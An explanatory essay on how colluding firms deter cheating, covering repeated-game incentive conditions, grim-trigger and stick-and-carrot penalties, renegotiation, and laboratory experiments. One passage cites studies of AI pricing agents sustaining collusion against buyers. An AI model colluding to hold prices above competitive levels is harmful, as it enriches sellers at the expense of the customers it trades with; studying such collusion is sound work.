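# How Colluders Deter Cheating: Penalties on Defectors in Repeated Games

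## Why colluders cheat, and how a threat can stop them

Collusion is an understanding among rivals to compete less hard than they otherwise would. Sellers who collude keep prices high, restrict output or divide customers among themselves. Bidders who collude agree in advance who will win an auction and let that bidder win at a low price. Together the members earn more than they would by competing, at the expense of the people they trade with. But each member has a reason to break the agreement, and because most countries forbid open agreements of this kind, the others cannot enforce it in court.

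Economists study the problem mostly with the theory of repeated games, which deals with the same players meeting over and over. They argue that members keep to the agreement when they expect the others to make cheating unprofitable. It is harder to say when that expectation is reasonable.

### One day's pricing

Suppose two firms sell an identical good. Each can make it for €10 a unit, and buyers go to whichever firm is cheaper, splitting evenly if the prices are equal. A monopolist would charge €20, and buyers would take ten units a day at that price. If both firms charge €20, each sells five units a day and makes a profit of €50. If one charges €19.99 instead, it sells all ten units and makes just under €100, while the other sells nothing.

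This single day's pricing is the stage game, the one-period game that the firms will play repeatedly. A Nash equilibrium of the stage game is a pair of prices at which neither firm can gain by changing only its own price. No shared price above €10 is an equilibrium, since either firm could nearly double its profit by charging a cent less. The undercutting stops only at €10, where there is no profit left to take. Any price above €10 is supracompetitive.

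Let $\pi^C$ be a firm's profit in a period when every firm complies (€50 here), $\pi^D$ its profit when it alone cheats in the most profitable way (nearly €100), and $\pi^N$ its profit when every firm plays the stage game's equilibrium (zero). Firms that meet for only one day will cheat, whatever they promised each other beforehand. Stigler (1964) turned economists' attention to this problem in *A Theory of Oligopoly*, where he presented it almost as an axiom of human behaviour that an agreement must be enforced if breaking it is profitable.

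### The incentive condition

Now suppose the firms compete every day, with no known last day. Each firm can base today's price on what happened before, so a strategy is a rule that gives a price for every possible history. The best-known strategy for colluders is the grim trigger, in which each firm charges the collusive price until anyone cheats, then competes forever.

Whether the threat works depends on how much the firms care about future profit. The discount factor, δ, measures this as the value today of one euro of profit next period, and it lies between 0 and 1. With an interest rate of R per period and no risk, δ equals 1/(1+R), so a rate of 5 per cent gives a δ of about 0.95.

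A firm that complies for ever earns $\pi^C$ today, $\pi^C$ tomorrow (worth $\delta\pi^C$ now), and so on. Since $1+\delta+\delta^2+\dots$ adds up to $1/(1-\delta)$, the whole stream is worth $\pi^C/(1-\delta)$. A firm that cheats earns $\pi^D$ once and $\pi^N$ in every later period. Complying is at least as good when

$$\frac{\pi^C}{1-\delta} \;\ge\; \pi^D + \frac{\delta\,\pi^N}{1-\delta}.$$

This is the incentive condition. Multiplying through by $1-\delta$ and collecting the terms in δ gives

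$$\delta \;\ge\; \frac{\pi^D-\pi^C}{\pi^D-\pi^N}.$$

The numerator is the extra profit a firm makes today by cheating, and the denominator is how much its daily profit falls between the day it cheats and the competitive days that follow. For the two firms above, the fraction is (100 − 50)/(100 − 0), so δ must be at least 0.5. A firm that values tomorrow's euro at 60 cents will comply, because colluding is worth €125 to it and cheating is worth €100. At 40 cents, colluding is worth only about €83, so the firm cheats.

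Collusion is self-enforcing if it passes this test for every member without outside help. The term "smart collusion" refers to the same thing but emphasizes its design, in which the rules themselves include penalties strong enough to make cheating unprofitable.

Researchers still use this old condition. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) applies it to two sellers that are AI agents and gives each its own discount factor. Both must meet the condition, so whether collusion holds depends on the less patient seller. *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms* (2023) extends the requirement from the grim trigger to any penalty. Today's gain from undercutting, $\pi^D-\pi^C$, must not exceed δ times the difference between what the firm's future is worth if it complies and what it is worth if rivals catch it undercutting. If getting caught would not reduce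 a firm's future profits, a supracompetitive price fails this test, however patient the firms are.

### More sellers, slower detection, shorter wars

With n equal sellers instead of two, each complier gets only a 1/n share of the collusive profit, while a cheat can still take all of it. The threshold becomes $1-1/n$. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003), a report for the European Commission, points out that an extra seller weakens collusion in two ways. Cheating gains more, because there are more rivals to take sales from, and complying earns less. The report also expresses the threshold as an interest rate, so that collusion survives as long as the rate per period stays below 1/(n−1).

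The last column of the table anticipates a matter taken up below, the length of price war that suffices when δ is 0.9.

| Equal sellers | Lowest δ that sustains collusion | Highest interest rate per period | Shortest sufficient price war at δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 100% | 2 periods |
| 3 | 0.67 | 50% | 3 periods |
| 4 | 0.75 | 33% | 4 periods |
| 5 | 0.80 | 25% | 6 periods |
| 10 | 0.90 | 11% | endless |

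If the sellers are unequal, the smallest one matters most. A firm with a share s of the collusive sales needs a δ of at least 1 − s, so a firm with a fifth of the market is as hard to hold as one of five equals, even if it faces a single large rival. (Ivaldi and colleagues warn against reading too much into this, since lopsided shares usually come from differences in cost or quality, which complicate collusion in their own right.)

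The height of the price doesn't affect whether firms can sustain collusion. Halving the margin halves both the temptation to cheat and the penalty, so firms can sustain either every price between €10 and €20 or none of them. This result is specific to this very simple market. In other markets, firms too impatient to sustain the monopoly price can often sustain a lower one.

A "period" here is the time between the cheating and the response. Suppose the other firm needs two days to notice. The cheating firm then takes the whole market twice, earning 100 + 100δ. At a δ of 0.6 that is €160, more than the €125 from complying, although it would have complied if its rival had reacted the next day. With the two-day lag, two sellers need $\delta^2 \ge 1/2$, or a δ of about 0.71. For a lag of T periods the threshold is $(1/2)^{1/T}$, and Ivaldi and colleagues get the same threshold for firms that compete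 only every T periods and for firms whose prices stay fixed that long.

Buyers can make cheating more tempting by placing larger, less frequent orders. When the US government has bought vaccines in bulk, for example, a firm that cheated stood to gain more at once and wait longer for the penalty. Ellison (2022), in a lecture at MIT, gives the extreme case of a new generation of fighter jets ordered once every fifteen years. Two arms makers might agree on the price, but the loser couldn't punish a betrayal until the next generation was ordered.

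Other features of a market affect the same inequality by changing how future profits compare with today's. If there is a 50 per cent chance in each coming period that an outsider appears and drives the price down to cost, two sellers need a δ of 0.67 instead of 0.5, because a price war would destroy less collusive profit. Without that risk, they need only about 0.45 in a market that grows by 10 per cent a period, and about 0.56 in one that shrinks by 10 per cent. Random swings in demand make collusion harder to sustain during booms. If demand varies between 50 per cent above and 50 per cent below its average, the threshold rises to 0.6, because a firm that cheats in a good period gains an unusually large profit but its later losses are of ordinary size.

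Firms that meet in several markets can deter cheating in one by threatening to end collusion in all of them. Nilssen's Oslo lecture slides, *Dynamic oligopoly theory*, give an example with one market that opens every period and another that opens every second period. On its own, the slower market can sustain collusion only if the discount factor is at least 0.71, as just derived. If the same two firms serve both markets and make this threat, a discount factor of about 0.59 is enough to sustain collusion in both.

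A price war does not always have to last forever to deter cheating. Let δ be 0.9, and suppose the two firms threaten to price at cost for a fixed number of days and then return to €20. Cheating gains €50 today. A one-day war would cost the cheat the €50 it would have earned tomorrow, which is worth €45 today, so the threat is too weak. A second day would cost another €40.50, bringing the total to €85.50, which is enough to keep the firm honest. Ellison remarks of a similar model that two periods are often enough and three nearly always are, because a cheat in a two-firm market gains half the monopoly profit once and then loses the same amount in each period of the war. With more sellers, the cheat gains more and loses less per period, so the wars in the table get longer, and ten sellers at a δ of 0.9 can sustain collusion only by threatening a permanent war.

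In this model, firms have no reason to threaten a short price war rather than an endless one. Every firm sees every price and none cheats, so the war never happens and threatening a longer one costs nothing extra. Length starts to matter when bad luck can look like cheating, because firms then sometimes have to fight price wars even though nobody cheated. The American railroad cartel of the 1880s may have fought some wars of this kind, though Ellison calls it an open question whether actual cheating or suspicious swings in demand set off its price wars.

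### Secret price cuts

The arithmetic so far assumes that rivals notice the cheating, that the penalty costs the cheat more than it gained, and that the other firms are willing to impose the penalty once cheating occurs. *Markets are competitive if and only if P != NP* (2026) treats collusion as a set of computing problems, divided in roughly the same way: firms must find prices that yield the joint profit they want, work out from observed prices and quantities whether any firm has deviated, and find a response that keeps the deviator's best possible profit below some ceiling.

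Stigler thought that enforcing a collusive agreement consists basically of detecting price cuts, because once rivals know about a cut they will match it, and it is no longer profitable. A cartel whose members can't monitor each other's conduct well has to either keep its price close to the competitive level, so that there is little to gain by cheating, or limit itself to the part of the market it can monitor.

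Suppose that rivals have a 1 per cent chance of hearing about any one secret discount. A seller who gives the discount to n customers escapes notice with probability $0.99^n$. With 100 customers, the chance that a rival hears of at least one discount is 63 per cent, and with 1,000 it is practically certain. A seller can therefore cheat safely only with a few large buyers, so Stigler predicted that small shops would pay the collusive price while chain stores and industrial customers got discounts. He expected collusion to work best against governments, because they open sealed bids in public and announce who bid what. He expected it to be weakest where the important buyers keep changing, as in construction, because a seller cannot tell whether a rival took a customer by cheating or the customer would have gone elsewhere anyway.

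In most markets sellers have to infer cheating from lost business. *Introduction to Stigler's Theory of Oligopoly* (2010) compares this with a game played with a die that may be loaded. Losing 20 rounds out of 50, where chance predicts about 15, is much weaker evidence of a loaded die than losing 400 out of 1,000. Stigler calculated that with ten sellers, 100 buyers and a 90 per cent chance that a buyer returns to its usual supplier, a cheat can take about 5 per cent of its normal sales from each rival before the losses look suspicious, raising its total sales by about half. If the nine victims pool their figures, it can gain only about 29 per cent. Having more customers per seller also helps the cartel because random losses average out, but the temptation to cheat falls only with the square root of the number of buyers.

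Stigler acknowledged that his evidence was thin. Among eight steel products in 1939, for instance, those whose prices varied most from buyer to buyer also had the largest average discounts from the list price. Stigler took this as a sign that poor information leads to price-cutting. He may be right, but a few deep discounts will automatically raise both the average discount and the variation in prices.

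A larger gap in the theory is that detection alone does not deter cheating. Suppose the rival of the firm that charged €19.99 has found out by the next morning, and both go back to €20. The cheating firm has made an extra €50 and lost nothing. If rivals only match a cut and then restore the old price, a seller might as well cheat whenever it can.

### Would anyone carry out the threat?

*A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames* (Friedman, 1971) covers what happens after detection ("supergame" was the word for an ordinary game repeated without end). Its players use the grim trigger, so after any deviation they go back to the stage game's equilibrium and stay there. If they are patient enough, this threat can sustain any outcome that gives every player more than that equilibrium does.

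The scheme holds together only if the rival believes the penalty would be carried out. Suppose a firm threatens to give its product away for a year if its rival cheats. If the rival believed this, it would behave, and the firm would never have to carry out the threat. But if the rival cheated anyway, the firm would have to choose between a ruinous year and dropping the threat, and a rival that foresees this choice has no reason to be afraid. Game theorists exclude such bluffs by requiring a subgame-perfect equilibrium, a set of strategies that are best replies to one another after every possible history, including those in which somebody has cheated. Friedman's penalty meets this requirement because once both firms expect a price of €10 for ever, neither can do better by charging anything else.

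Friedman's paper dealt explicitly only with Nash equilibria, as Fudenberg and Maskin (1986) later noted in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, but its strategies also meet the stricter test. Friedman argued in the introduction that the usual notion of a threat makes no sense in such games, and replaced it with "temptation". He had a point, since nobody in the model has to be angry or keep a promise of revenge. Each firm stops trusting the other and looks after itself.

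For the two price-setting firms, this is also the harshest possible penalty. A firm can always decline to sell, so its rival can never push its profit below zero, and competition already brings it to zero. No other threat could lower the threshold below 0.5. In other markets, such as those where firms choose quantities, competition leaves every firm some profit, so harsher penalties are possible if the punishers have a reason to carry them out.

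Even the mild penalty may not be credible. After one firm cheats, both would be better off ignoring it and returning to €20. If they expect to agree to this, the threat is empty. Subgame perfection does not rule this out, because it tests only whether one firm can gain by changing its own conduct, not whether both can gain by changing theirs together. Ellison makes the same point about price wars that follow a suspicious fall in sales. Everyone may know that nobody cheated, but the firms still have to fight, because a war they could cancel by agreement would not deter cheating.

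The threat also works only if there is a later day on which to punish cheating. Suppose the two firms know that the market will close after thirty days. On day 30 neither firm can be punished later, so both price at cost. They will do this whatever happens on day 29, so a firm that cheats on day 29 loses nothing the next day, and both price at cost on day 29 too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier day, back to day 1, so the firms never collude.

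This unravelling happens only if the stage game has a single equilibrium. If it had two, one worth €30 to each firm and the other worth €5, the firms could agree to finish with the good one if everybody had behaved and with the bad one otherwise. Both endings are equilibria, so both are credible, and the prospect of losing €25 on the last day can deter a firm from cheating the day before. Fudenberg and Maskin discuss another way to avoid the unravelling, in which each player sees a small chance that the other is the sort who retaliates even at a loss. A perfectly rational player can then gain by acting like that sort for most of the game. They add that, in anecdotes and experiments, people do tend to cooperate in long games with a known end, contrary to the unravelling argument. Real sellers also seldom know which day will be the last.

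### What the folk theorem leaves open

Friedman's result belongs to a family called folk theorems, because the oldest of them circulated among game theorists in the 1950s before anyone had published it. An outcome is individually rational if it gives every player more than the others could hold that player to by doing their worst. Under the original theorem, sufficiently patient players in a game repeated without end can sustain any feasible, individually rational outcome as a Nash equilibrium. The proof relied on punishing a deviator as hard as possible for ever, which the punishers might not want to do. Fudenberg and Maskin showed that with two players the result still holds when every threat has to be believable. With three or more, it also needs a condition on the payoffs, which in effect ensures that the group can reward the punishers without rewarding the deviator.

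Once δ reaches 0.5, our two firms can settle at €20, €14 or €10.50, or they can compete in every period, and each of these outcomes is a subgame-perfect equilibrium. Ivaldi and colleagues note that theory identifies the possible equilibria but does not yet predict which will emerge. Harrington (2015), in *Theory of Collusion*, separates three questions that are easy to confuse: whether a collusive arrangement would be stable, whether the firms want to move to it, and whether they can coordinate the move. The incentive condition concerns only stability.

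The formula predicts collusion poorly. Ellison observes that a δ of 0.99 is about right for a period of a month or less. At that δ, the formula implies that a hundred firms could sustain the monopoly price even if they took a whole month to notice a price cut, and hardly anyone thinks markets with a hundred firms behave that way. He concludes that collusion is harder than the model implies, most likely for the reason Stigler gave, that firms often cannot tell whether their rivals have cheated. The thresholds are best used to compare conditions, such as how a tenth seller or a slower response makes collusion more fragile, and are a poor guide to whether a particular industry colludes.

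### Explicit and tacit collusion

Firms can settle on one of the many equilibria by talking. An agreement reached this way is explicit collusion, which cartel laws punish. In tacit collusion, firms reach a similar outcome without an agreement, because each understands from the others' conduct that price cuts will bring retaliation. Ivaldi and colleagues remark that "tacit coordination" would be the better legal term, because it need not involve collusion in the legal sense.

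The incentive condition contains only profits and a discount factor, so it does not distinguish firms that talk from firms that collude without talking. The economists Awaya and Krishna note that communication does not raise a cartel's profits in most repeated-game models, so the standard theory does not justify the sharp distinction that the law draws. Yet they also cite evidence from practice that many firms, even in markets with only two, could not collude successfully without talking. Fonseca and Normann (2012) offer the natural explanation that when a game has many collusive equilibria, players need to coordinate on one, and talking can let them do so even when what they say isn't binding.

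Firms that do not talk may still raise prices, though probably by less than firms that do. *A Theory of Tacit Collusion* (Harrington 2011) models sellers who all know that the others will at least match a price increase, but have no shared understanding of who should go first or how high to go. Prices rise as one firm or another takes the lead, then level off below the best price the incentive condition would allow.

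Prices can also be high without any threat. Farrell's *The Oligopoly Problem, Trigger Strategies, and "Coordinated Effects"* describes sellers who respond to one another's moves in ways that happen to weaken competition, but who have no common target and no wish to penalise anyone for missing one. This is neither explicit nor tacit collusion in the sense above, nor is it smart collusion, though a customer might not be able to tell from the price.

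In an experiment by Fonseca, Li and Normann (2018), groups of two, four and six players acted as competing firms that chose how much to produce. Some groups could exchange non-binding written messages, and others could not communicate. Without communication, pairs colluded more easily than larger groups, as the theory would suggest. When players could write to each other, the number of firms made no significant difference to the outcome, so the largest groups gained the most from communicating. If this holds in real markets, the markets where the incentive condition is easiest to satisfy may not be the places to look for illegal cartels, because two firms that can collude without meeting have little reason to risk a meeting.

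## The quantity-setting duopoly: how harsh a penalty can be and still be believed

Unlike the price-setters above, firms that choose how much to produce still make some profit when they compete. A return to competition would therefore leave a cheat with some profit, so its rival can threaten a harsher penalty, provided that the rival would carry it out.

### Two firms choosing quantities

Suppose two firms each choose how much to produce (a Cournot duopoly). Production costs nothing, and the price is 1 − Q, where Q is their total output. A monopolist would sell 1/2 at a price of 1/2 and earn 1/4. Two colluding firms can split this profit by producing 1/4 each, with each earning $\pi^C = 1/8$.

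If one firm keeps to 1/4 and the other produces q, the price is 3/4 − q and the cheat earns q(3/4 − q). This is largest at q = 3/8, where the price falls to 3/8 and the cheat earns $\pi^D = 9/64$. That is only 1/64 more than it would have made by complying, whereas a price-cutter nearly doubles its profit. In the usual equilibrium of the stage game each firm produces 1/3, the price is 1/3, and $\pi^N = 1/9$. Putting these profits into the incentive condition for the grim trigger gives

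$$\delta \;\ge\; \frac{9/64-1/8}{9/64-1/9} \;=\; \frac{9}{17} \;\approx\; 0.53.$$

The threshold is slightly higher than the 0.5 that two price-setting firms need. The temptation to cheat is much weaker, but the threshold is still higher because the penalty is weaker too. Competition lowers each firm's profit by only 1/72 per period, from 1/8 to 1/9.

MIT OpenCourseWare's *Application*, a chapter of lecture notes on implicit cartels, works through this model for any number of firms. The threshold rises to 0.75 with ten firms and approaches 1 as the number grows. Firms with a δ below the threshold can still restrict output somewhat. With a δ of 0.4, two firms using the grim trigger can hold their output to about 0.27 each and earn 0.124 each, barely less than the full 0.125. A harsher penalty would therefore add very little profit for this pair, and the duopoly is useful mainly because it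 is easy to calculate.

### The stick and the carrot

Let δ be 0.5, which is slightly too low for the grim trigger to deter cheating. If the firms compete forever after a deviation, the cheat loses 1/72 in every later period. At this δ, those losses are worth 1/72 today, which is less than the 1/64 gained by cheating.

Now suppose the firms agree that the day after anyone cheats, both will produce 3/8 and then go back to colluding. On that day the price drops to 1/4, below the competitive price of 1/3, and each firm earns 3/32. This is 1/32 less than it earns on a collusive day. The loss is worth 1/64 today, which exactly cancels the gain from cheating. One day of this punishment is therefore enough to deter cheating, even though a permanent return to ordinary competition would not be.

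But the firms must be willing to carry out the penalty. On the bad day, a firm whose rival produces 3/8 would earn the most that day by producing 5/16, which would bring in 1/256 more than complying. To deter this, the agreement requires both firms to repeat the bad day if either fails to produce 3/8. Refusing therefore delays the return to collusion, which costs the firm 1/64 in present value, four times what it gains.

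This is a stick-and-carrot scheme. The firms are always in one of two states, and they move to the carrot state (collusion) whenever both did what they were supposed to do the day before, and to the stick state otherwise. Let $\pi^S$ be a firm's profit when both carry out the penalty, and $\hat\pi^S$ its profit if it alone refuses in the most profitable way. The scheme is a subgame-perfect equilibrium when

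$$\text{carrot state:}\quad \pi^D-\pi^C \;\le\; \delta\,(\pi^C-\pi^S)$$

$$\text{stick state:}\quad \hat\pi^S-\pi^S \;\le\; \delta\,(\pi^C-\pi^S).$$

The left side is what a firm gains today by disobeying. The right side is the same in both states because a firm that disobeys in either one spends tomorrow in the stick state instead of colluding. From the day after tomorrow the firm colludes either way, so later periods don't affect the comparison.

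A harsher stick lowers the δ needed in the carrot state. Suppose each firm floods the market with an output of 1, as much as all the buyers together would take for nothing. The price is zero and so is $\pi^S$. A firm that refuses to flood gains nothing either, since its rival's output alone keeps the price at zero, so the stick condition holds for any δ. The carrot condition becomes 1/64 ≤ δ/8, or

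$$\delta \;\ge\; \frac18.$$

The amount firms produce in the stick state matters even when the price stays at zero. If each firm produced only 1/2, the price would still be zero, but a firm could cut its output to 1/4, raise the price to 1/4 and earn 1/16. The stick condition would then be 1/16 ≤ δ/8, so the firms would carry out the penalty only if δ were at least 0.5. Deterring cheating on the collusive agreement would require a δ of only 1/8, so the scheme is limited by whether firms are patient enough to carry out the penalty.

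The assumption of zero production cost makes harsh penalties a little too easy to believe. Flooding the market costs a firm nothing, and two firms that each produce 1 are even in an (odd) equilibrium of the stage game, because neither can earn more than zero by changing its output. If each unit costs 0.01 to produce, flooding causes real losses, and a firm will bear them only for the sake of the collusion that follows. With δ = 1/9, the most the firms would be willing to produce as a penalty is about 1.53 each, six times the collusive output. Each firm then loses 0.0153 in the penalty period, which equals the present value of its profits from resuming collusion in the next period.

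At that point, being punished is worth zero to the firm overall. No believable penalty can be worse, because the firm could instead stop producing for good and earn nothing. So even the harshest penalty deters cheating only if colluding for ever is worth at least as much as cheating once and then earning nothing, which for two firms requires a δ of at least 1/9.

### One penalty for every offence

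Abreu (1988), in *On the Theory of Infinitely Repeated Games with Discounting*, proved that something like the two-state scheme is enough in general. A strategy in a repeated game can specify a different response to each of infinitely many histories, but players need far less. Any path of play that some subgame-perfect equilibrium in pure strategies can produce is also the outcome of a "simple" one, made up of one initial path and one penalty path for each player. Two firms therefore need three paths, and in the stick-and-carrot scheme the two penalty paths are the same.

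A player considering cheating weighs today's gain against the value of everything that follows. When players discount the future, each has a worst equilibrium, the one that gives it the lowest payoff. The others can threaten a player with its own worst equilibrium after any deviation. If that doesn't deter a particular deviation, no other believable threat will. Abreu calls the set of these worst equilibria, one for each player, an optimal penal code.

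A player's penalty therefore need not depend on how it deviated. A firm that exceeds its quota by a tenth can face the same punishment as one that doubles its output. If a firm tries to escape its punishment, the same punishment can start again. Criminal law usually sets larger penalties for larger offences, but in the model there is no reason to make the penalty milder for small deviations, because the threat deters them all and is never carried out.

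At least one real cartel showed more restraint. The American sugar refiners, whose trade association met weekly from the late 1920s, typically let an occasional violation pass, matched open violations in kind and degree, and reserved severe retaliation for massive cheating. That makes sense if firms sometimes make mistakes or misread one another, because imposing the same severe penalty for every violation is then expensive.

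Abreu had already applied the idea to firms choosing quantities, in *Extremal Equilibria of Oligopolistic Supergames* (1986). Among penalties that treat all the firms alike, the harshest has two phases: one period of punishment (the stick), then the most collusive output that the threat of this same punishment can sustain (the carrot). The carrot has to be as attractive as possible because it makes the firms willing to suffer the stick. Solving a pair of equations gives both phases.

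*A note on Abreu (1986)* (2005) explains when penalties that treat the firms differently can be harsher than symmetric ones. If the harshest symmetric penalty reduces the value of a firm's future profits to zero, no penalty can be harsher, but if that value stays above zero, an asymmetric penalty can leave the cheat with less. Asymmetric penalties are complicated, and the firm that does worse at one stage may do better at another.

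### What limits severity

Abreu's 1986 model assumes that the price stays above zero however much the firms produce. With a positive unit cost, a firm that produces enough can then lose any amount of money, so the stick can be as heavy as the firms like. Billette de Villemeur, Flochel and Versaevel (2012), in *Optimal Collusion with Limited Liability*, observe that most later work borrowed the one-period stick but dropped this assumption, usually without remark. In many markets the assumption is false. Buyers may want only so much of the good even when it is free, or the firms may lack the capacity to flood the market. Investors may not put up with heavy losses, and a legal price floor can rule out the lowest prices. (When Québec introduced a floor for petrol, price wars became milder but lasted longer.)

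Without such a limit, a single severe period works as well as any longer penalty. With one, the firms can punish for longer instead, but Billette de Villemeur and colleagues find that this generally makes up for only part of the missing severity. They also find that some penalty of finite length always does as well as an endless one.

Suppose that four firms face the same demand as before, production is free, and none can supply more than a quarter of what buyers would take at a price of zero. A cheat gains 1/32 by doubling its output from 1/8 to 1/4, the most it can produce. One day at a price of zero costs the cheat its collusive profit of 1/16, so this penalty deters cheating only if δ is at least 0.5. Adding a second, milder day lowers the required δ to 0.4, and a longer price war cannot lower it further. The limit comes from the first day, when the other three firms can supply only 3/4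 between them. The punished firm can therefore always make a small profit by holding back some output, and it would not go along with a penalty that left it with less.

If the same four firms have a unit cost of 1/11, they lose money on a day at a price of zero, and one such day is enough at a δ of 0.39. Higher costs make collusion easier here because the firms have more to lose in a price war. *Optimal Collusion with Limited Severity Constraint* (Billette de Villemeur, Flochel and Versaevel, 2009), an earlier version of the work, calculates when the limit on severity matters in a linear market of this kind. Two or three firms never reach the limit, whatever their costs, but four or more do unless their unit cost is high enough or their products are different enough.

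They offer this as a possible explanation for George Symeonidis's empirical finding that collusion was more likely in capital-intensive industries. The usual explanation is that expensive plant keeps new firms out. Both explanations may be true, and a link between capital intensity and collusion isn't enough to distinguish them.

The threshold of 1/8 assumes that each firm alone could supply the whole quantity demanded at a price of zero. If each can supply at most half that quantity, the best one-day penalty has each firm producing 5/12, and the required δ rises to 9/32, or about 0.28, which is still far below the grim trigger's 0.53.

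The best penalty is easy to find when the firms are identical, but it may be hard to find when they are many and different. *Markets are competitive if and only if P != NP*, from February 2026, argues that the problem is NP-hard, which means that no method can solve every large case quickly unless P equals NP, a question that remains open. In the proof, a cheat earns profits from many pairs of products. For each pair, at least one of two rivals must cut its price to wipe out the profit, and each cut costs that rival money. Finding the smallest group of rivals that covers every pair is a well-known hard problem called minimum vertex cover. The problem is hard only because the punishers are trying to keep their own costs down. The paper's formal definition of the punishment problem leaves out those costs, and without them the answer in this example is trivial, since every rival can cut its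 price. Colluders also don't need the best penalty, only one that is good enough. The paper's main theorem, that hard computation keeps markets competitive, also rests on an assumption stronger than P ≠ NP about how hard it is to detect cheating. Computational hardness therefore looks like a rather weak obstacle to punishment.

### Why not forgive?

A more serious objection, raised earlier against the grim trigger, applies to every penalty described so far. After one firm cheats, both would rather resume colluding than flood the market, and subgame perfection does not rule out their agreeing to do so.

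In the late 1980s several theorists, including Pearce (1987), Bernheim and Ray (1989), and Farrell and Maskin (1989), tried to build the objection into the theory. Farrell and Maskin pointed out that economists usually assume players will reach a good equilibrium, which seems to presuppose that they negotiate at the start. If they can negotiate then, they can presumably do so again after someone cheats.

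They call an equilibrium weakly renegotiation-proof if it never puts the players in a situation they would all swap for another one arising in the same equilibrium. The grim trigger and the symmetric stick and carrot both fail this test, because after a deviation both firms would prefer to be back where they started. Pearce's version allows harsher penalties. Players about to suffer a penalty will abandon it only if they could move to another agreement that works without ever imposing anything as bad. He reasoned that a group cannot sensibly cancel a punishment today in favour of an agreement that depends on the same punishment tomorrow.

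Colluders can get round the objection by making sure that somebody profits from the penalty. In the duopoly, suppose that after a firm cheats, it must produce nothing for a day while its victim produces the monopoly output of 1/2. The victim earns 1/4, twice its profit under collusion, so it has no reason to forgive the cheat. Even with side payments, no deal could make both firms better off, because their joint profit on the penalty day is 1/4, the same as when they collude.

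The difficult part is getting the cheat to stay away. With its rival producing 1/2, it could sneak back with an output of 1/4 and earn 1/16. If that restarts the penalty, it loses a day's collusive profit of 1/8, so it stays out when δ is at least 0.5. The firms can reduce this to 2/9, or about 0.22, by having the victim produce 2/3. The market then offers less to a cheat who comes back early, while the victim still earns 2/9 on the day, well above 1/8. (The victim would now prefer to produce a little less, so it too has to fear becoming the one who sits out.)

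| Penalty in the duopoly | Lowest δ | Would both firms rather cancel it? |
|---|---|---|
| Compete for ever | 0.53 | Yes |
| One day, both produce 5/12 | 0.28 | Yes |
| One day, both produce 1 | 0.125 | Yes |
| One day, cheat produces 0, victim 1/2 | 0.50 | No |
| One day, cheat produces 0, victim 2/3 | 0.22 | No |

The objection therefore rules out threats that would be disastrous for both firms, because neither could expect them to be carried out. But the firms can still have a penalty that neither would agree to cancel and that requires less patience than the grim trigger.

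### Making forgiveness expensive

McCutcheon (1997) suggested that competition law might solve the colluders' problem. If firms risk a fine whenever they meet to discuss prices, they will meet only when they have enough to gain. Setting up a cartel may be worth that risk when calling off a short price war is not. The law then prevents the later meeting that would have undermined the original agreement, without preventing the agreement itself.

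In the duopoly, starting a cartel can be worth much more to the firms than calling off a penalty. With a δ of 0.9, colluding for ever is worth 1.25 to each firm and competing for ever about 1.11, so the meeting that starts the cartel is worth 0.139 to each. If the penalty for cheating is a single day just harsh enough to deter it, with each firm producing about 0.343, calling off that day is worth only 0.017 to each firm. If the expected fine for a meeting is between 0.017 and 0.139, the firms will meet to form the cartel but not to forgive a cheat.

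This works only because the penalty is short. If the firms threatened to compete forever, calling off the penalty would be worth the same 0.139 as starting the cartel, so any fine small enough to leave the first meeting worthwhile would also leave a second one worthwhile. A cartel in this position does better with the mildest penalty that deters cheating, whereas Abreu's reasoning led to the harshest.

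Andersson and Wengström (2007), in *Do antitrust laws facilitate collusion?*, tested the idea in the laboratory. Pairs of subjects set prices repeatedly and could send each other non-binding messages, which were free in one treatment and had a low or high cost in the others. When messages cost money, the subjects sent fewer of them, their agreements were more stable, and prices were significantly higher. McCutcheon would have predicted this, but the results did not support her explanation, so something other than the cost of forgiving may have caused the effect. Harrington (2004), in *Cartel pricing dynamics in the presence of an antitrust authority*, also finds that antitrust law can make a cartel more stable and raise its prices, in a model where the members worry that their prices will arouse suspicion.

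### Threats and forgiveness in the laboratory

A document from a European wood pulp case contains a threat much like those in the theory. Finncell, which sold pulp for the Finnish producers, promised to respect ENCE's dominance in Spain if ENCE, the leading Spanish producer, raised its prices in other countries. If Finncell learned of prices below $360, it would reconsider. Cooper and Kühn (2014), in *Communication, Renegotiation, and the Scope for Collusion*, quote this document and report an experiment on the effects of such messages.

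Their subjects played a two-period game, choosing a low, medium or high price in each period. The table gives a player's earnings in points.

| Own price | Period 1, rival low | Rival medium | Rival high | Period 2, rival low | Rival medium | Rival high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 15 | 54 | 54 | 30 | 56 | 56 |
| Medium | −24 | 45 | 114 | 4 | 90 | 96 |
| High | −24 | −24 | 60 | 4 | 4 | 120 |

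The first period on its own has one equilibrium, in which both players choose low. The second period, which stands in for the future of a longer relationship, has three, because when both players choose the same price, neither can gain by changing it alone. If both choose high in the first period, a player can gain 54 points by switching to medium. The threat to play low in the second period is enough to deter this, because the cheat would lose 90 of the 120 points it would have earned there, but the threat to play medium would take away only 30.

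Cooper and Kühn chose this game because all players prefer the high-price equilibrium in the second period, which leaves no way to reward a punisher. If players can talk between the periods, renegotiation theory predicts that they will agree on high prices in the second period whatever happened in the first. Nobody will then fear punishment, so collusion in the first period should disappear.

The subjects were 346 students at Case Western Reserve University, who played up to 20 rounds of the game with a new, randomly chosen opponent each time. Nobody could communicate during the first ten rounds, and collusion had largely died out by round 10, when 86 per cent chose the low price in the first period and 4 per cent the high one. After that, one group continued without communication. A second could use a menu to propose prices for the first period, and a third could also use it to propose what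 to do in the second period if the other player complied or cheated. The remaining two groups could chat freely before the game, and one of them could chat again between the periods.

The menus helped only briefly. Even in the group that could specify penalties, only 12 per cent were choosing the high price by round 20. Of the players' explicit threats, 90 per cent were to play medium, which is too weak to deter anyone. Players who received a threat cheated on 65 per cent of their agreements, slightly more often than those who did not.

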